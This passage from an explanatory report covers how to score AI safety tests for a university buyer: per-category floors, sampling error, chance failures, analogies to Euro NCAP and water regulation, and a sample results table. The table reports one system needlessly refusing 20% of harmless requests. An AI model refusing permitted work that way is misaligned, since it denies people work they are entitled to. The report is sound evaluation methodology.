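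A floor therefore prevents offsetting between categories but not within them, so whoever defines the categories can weaken the floor. If the university merged weapons and hate speech into one category, B would have 85 violations in 2,000 answers, a safe rate of 95.75%, and would pass the 95% floor that it now fails.

The lower minimums also mean that the requirements for five stars will vary by year. The iX3 scored 73% for Safe Driving, which is enough for five stars in 2026 and 2027 but not in 2028. Euro NCAP told Autotouring that the car would then get five stars only if BMW made its optional steering assistance standard equipment.

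Manufacturers can also design their products just to meet the minimums. A Euro NCAP official, Palao, told Auto Express that some had tuned their driver-assistance systems to the tests at the expense of real driving. Palao said there was "a formula to get five stars and everyone knows how to do it". Since 2026, Euro NCAP has reserved the right to vary its test scenarios. An AI tester can also vary its prompts, but that doesn't give suppliers a reason to exceed the minimums. Having several levels, like Euro NCAP's stars, gives them a reason to aim for the next one.

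### Noisy categories and chance failures

Any rule based on the weakest result depends on how accurately that result is measured. Suppose a system's true safe rate is 97% in each of four categories, and the tester uses 1,000 prompts for each. Because of sampling error, the lowest measured rate will be about 96.4% on average. With twelve categories it will be about 96.1%, although the system is no less safe. If one category has only 100 prompts, its result will vary about three times as much as the others and will often be the lowest by chance.

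European water regulators use a "one out, all out" rule, under which a river's worst indicator determines its official status. Loga, Wierzchołowska-Dziedzic and Martyszunis (2018), in *The problem of water body status misclassification*, estimated how often waters in three Polish regions were put in the wrong class. Among those rated "good", between 22% and 52% had at least an even chance of being misclassified. The errors could run in either direction and were partly due to a shortage of measurements. But because one indicator determines the overall status, that status is as uncertain as the indicator, however well scientists have measured the rest.

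A worst-category rule may rank suppliers on the category with the weakest test. In the scores by Emmerson and colleagues, seven of the nine companies did worst on harmful manipulation, so the rule would rank those seven on manipulation alone. But the researchers' rewritten test items preserved the original harm least reliably in that category. A floor has a similar weakness if benchmarks use the same category name for different things, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell found for privacy. A supplier could then fail a privacy floor on one benchmark and pass it on another.

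Adding floors also makes a system more likely to fail one by chance, even in tests far larger than the 20 questions per risk in the Chinese example. If a system has a true violation rate of 4% in each of four unrelated categories, and each category is tested with 1,000 prompts, it has about an 18% chance of scoring below a 95% floor in at least one. With twelve categories, the chance is about 46%.

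The university could reduce these failures by rejecting a system only if the whole 95% interval for a category lies below the floor. But small tests have wide intervals, so suppliers would benefit from testing as little as possible. For grave harms, requiring the whole interval to lie above the floor makes more sense. System A passes this stricter test with 1,000 prompts per category, since its interval runs from 95.7% to 97.9%. It would fail with only 100 prompts and the same safe rate, and its supplier would have to pay for a larger test.

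### A one-page result

A one-page result can state the verdict first and still show what it depends on. Suppose the university accepts a violation rate of up to 5% in each harm category and a refusal rate of up to 10% on harmless requests, of which it tested 1,000. The figures in brackets are 95% intervals.

| | Limit | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verdict** | | **Meets all five limits** | **Misses two: weapons and needless refusals** |
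| Hate speech violations | 5% | 3.0% (2.1–4.3) | 0.5% (0.2–1.2) |
| Specialised advice violations | 5% | 3.0% (2.1–4.3) | 1.0% (0.5–1.8) |
| Self-harm violations | 5% | 3.0% (2.1–4.3) | 0.5% (0.2–1.2) |
| Weapons violations | 5% | 3.0% (2.1–4.3) | 8.0% (6.5–9.8) |
| All harmful requests answered | None set | 3.0% (2.5–3.6) | 2.5% (2.1–3.0) |
| Harmless requests refused | 10% | 4.0% (3.0–5.4) | 20.0% (17.6–22.6) |
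| Tested configuration | | October release, filters on, university's instructions | October release, filters on, university's instructions |

The page should also name the judge and the source of the prompts. Reynolds recommends reporting every result for a named configuration before combining it with others. A buyer needs to know the configuration to notice when an update has made the results out of date.

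A line on what the test left out, such as long conversations, would be worth including. In the survey by Emmerson and colleagues, 20 of the 21 users said they understood what the displayed score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

The university sets the limits by its own judgement, and a weapons limit of 5% is generous. Neither product would meet a weapons limit of 1%. A staff member who worried most about self-harm might want a self-harm limit of 2%, which would reject A and leave no acceptable product. The university should therefore decide the limits, and what it will do if no product meets them, before anyone sees the results.
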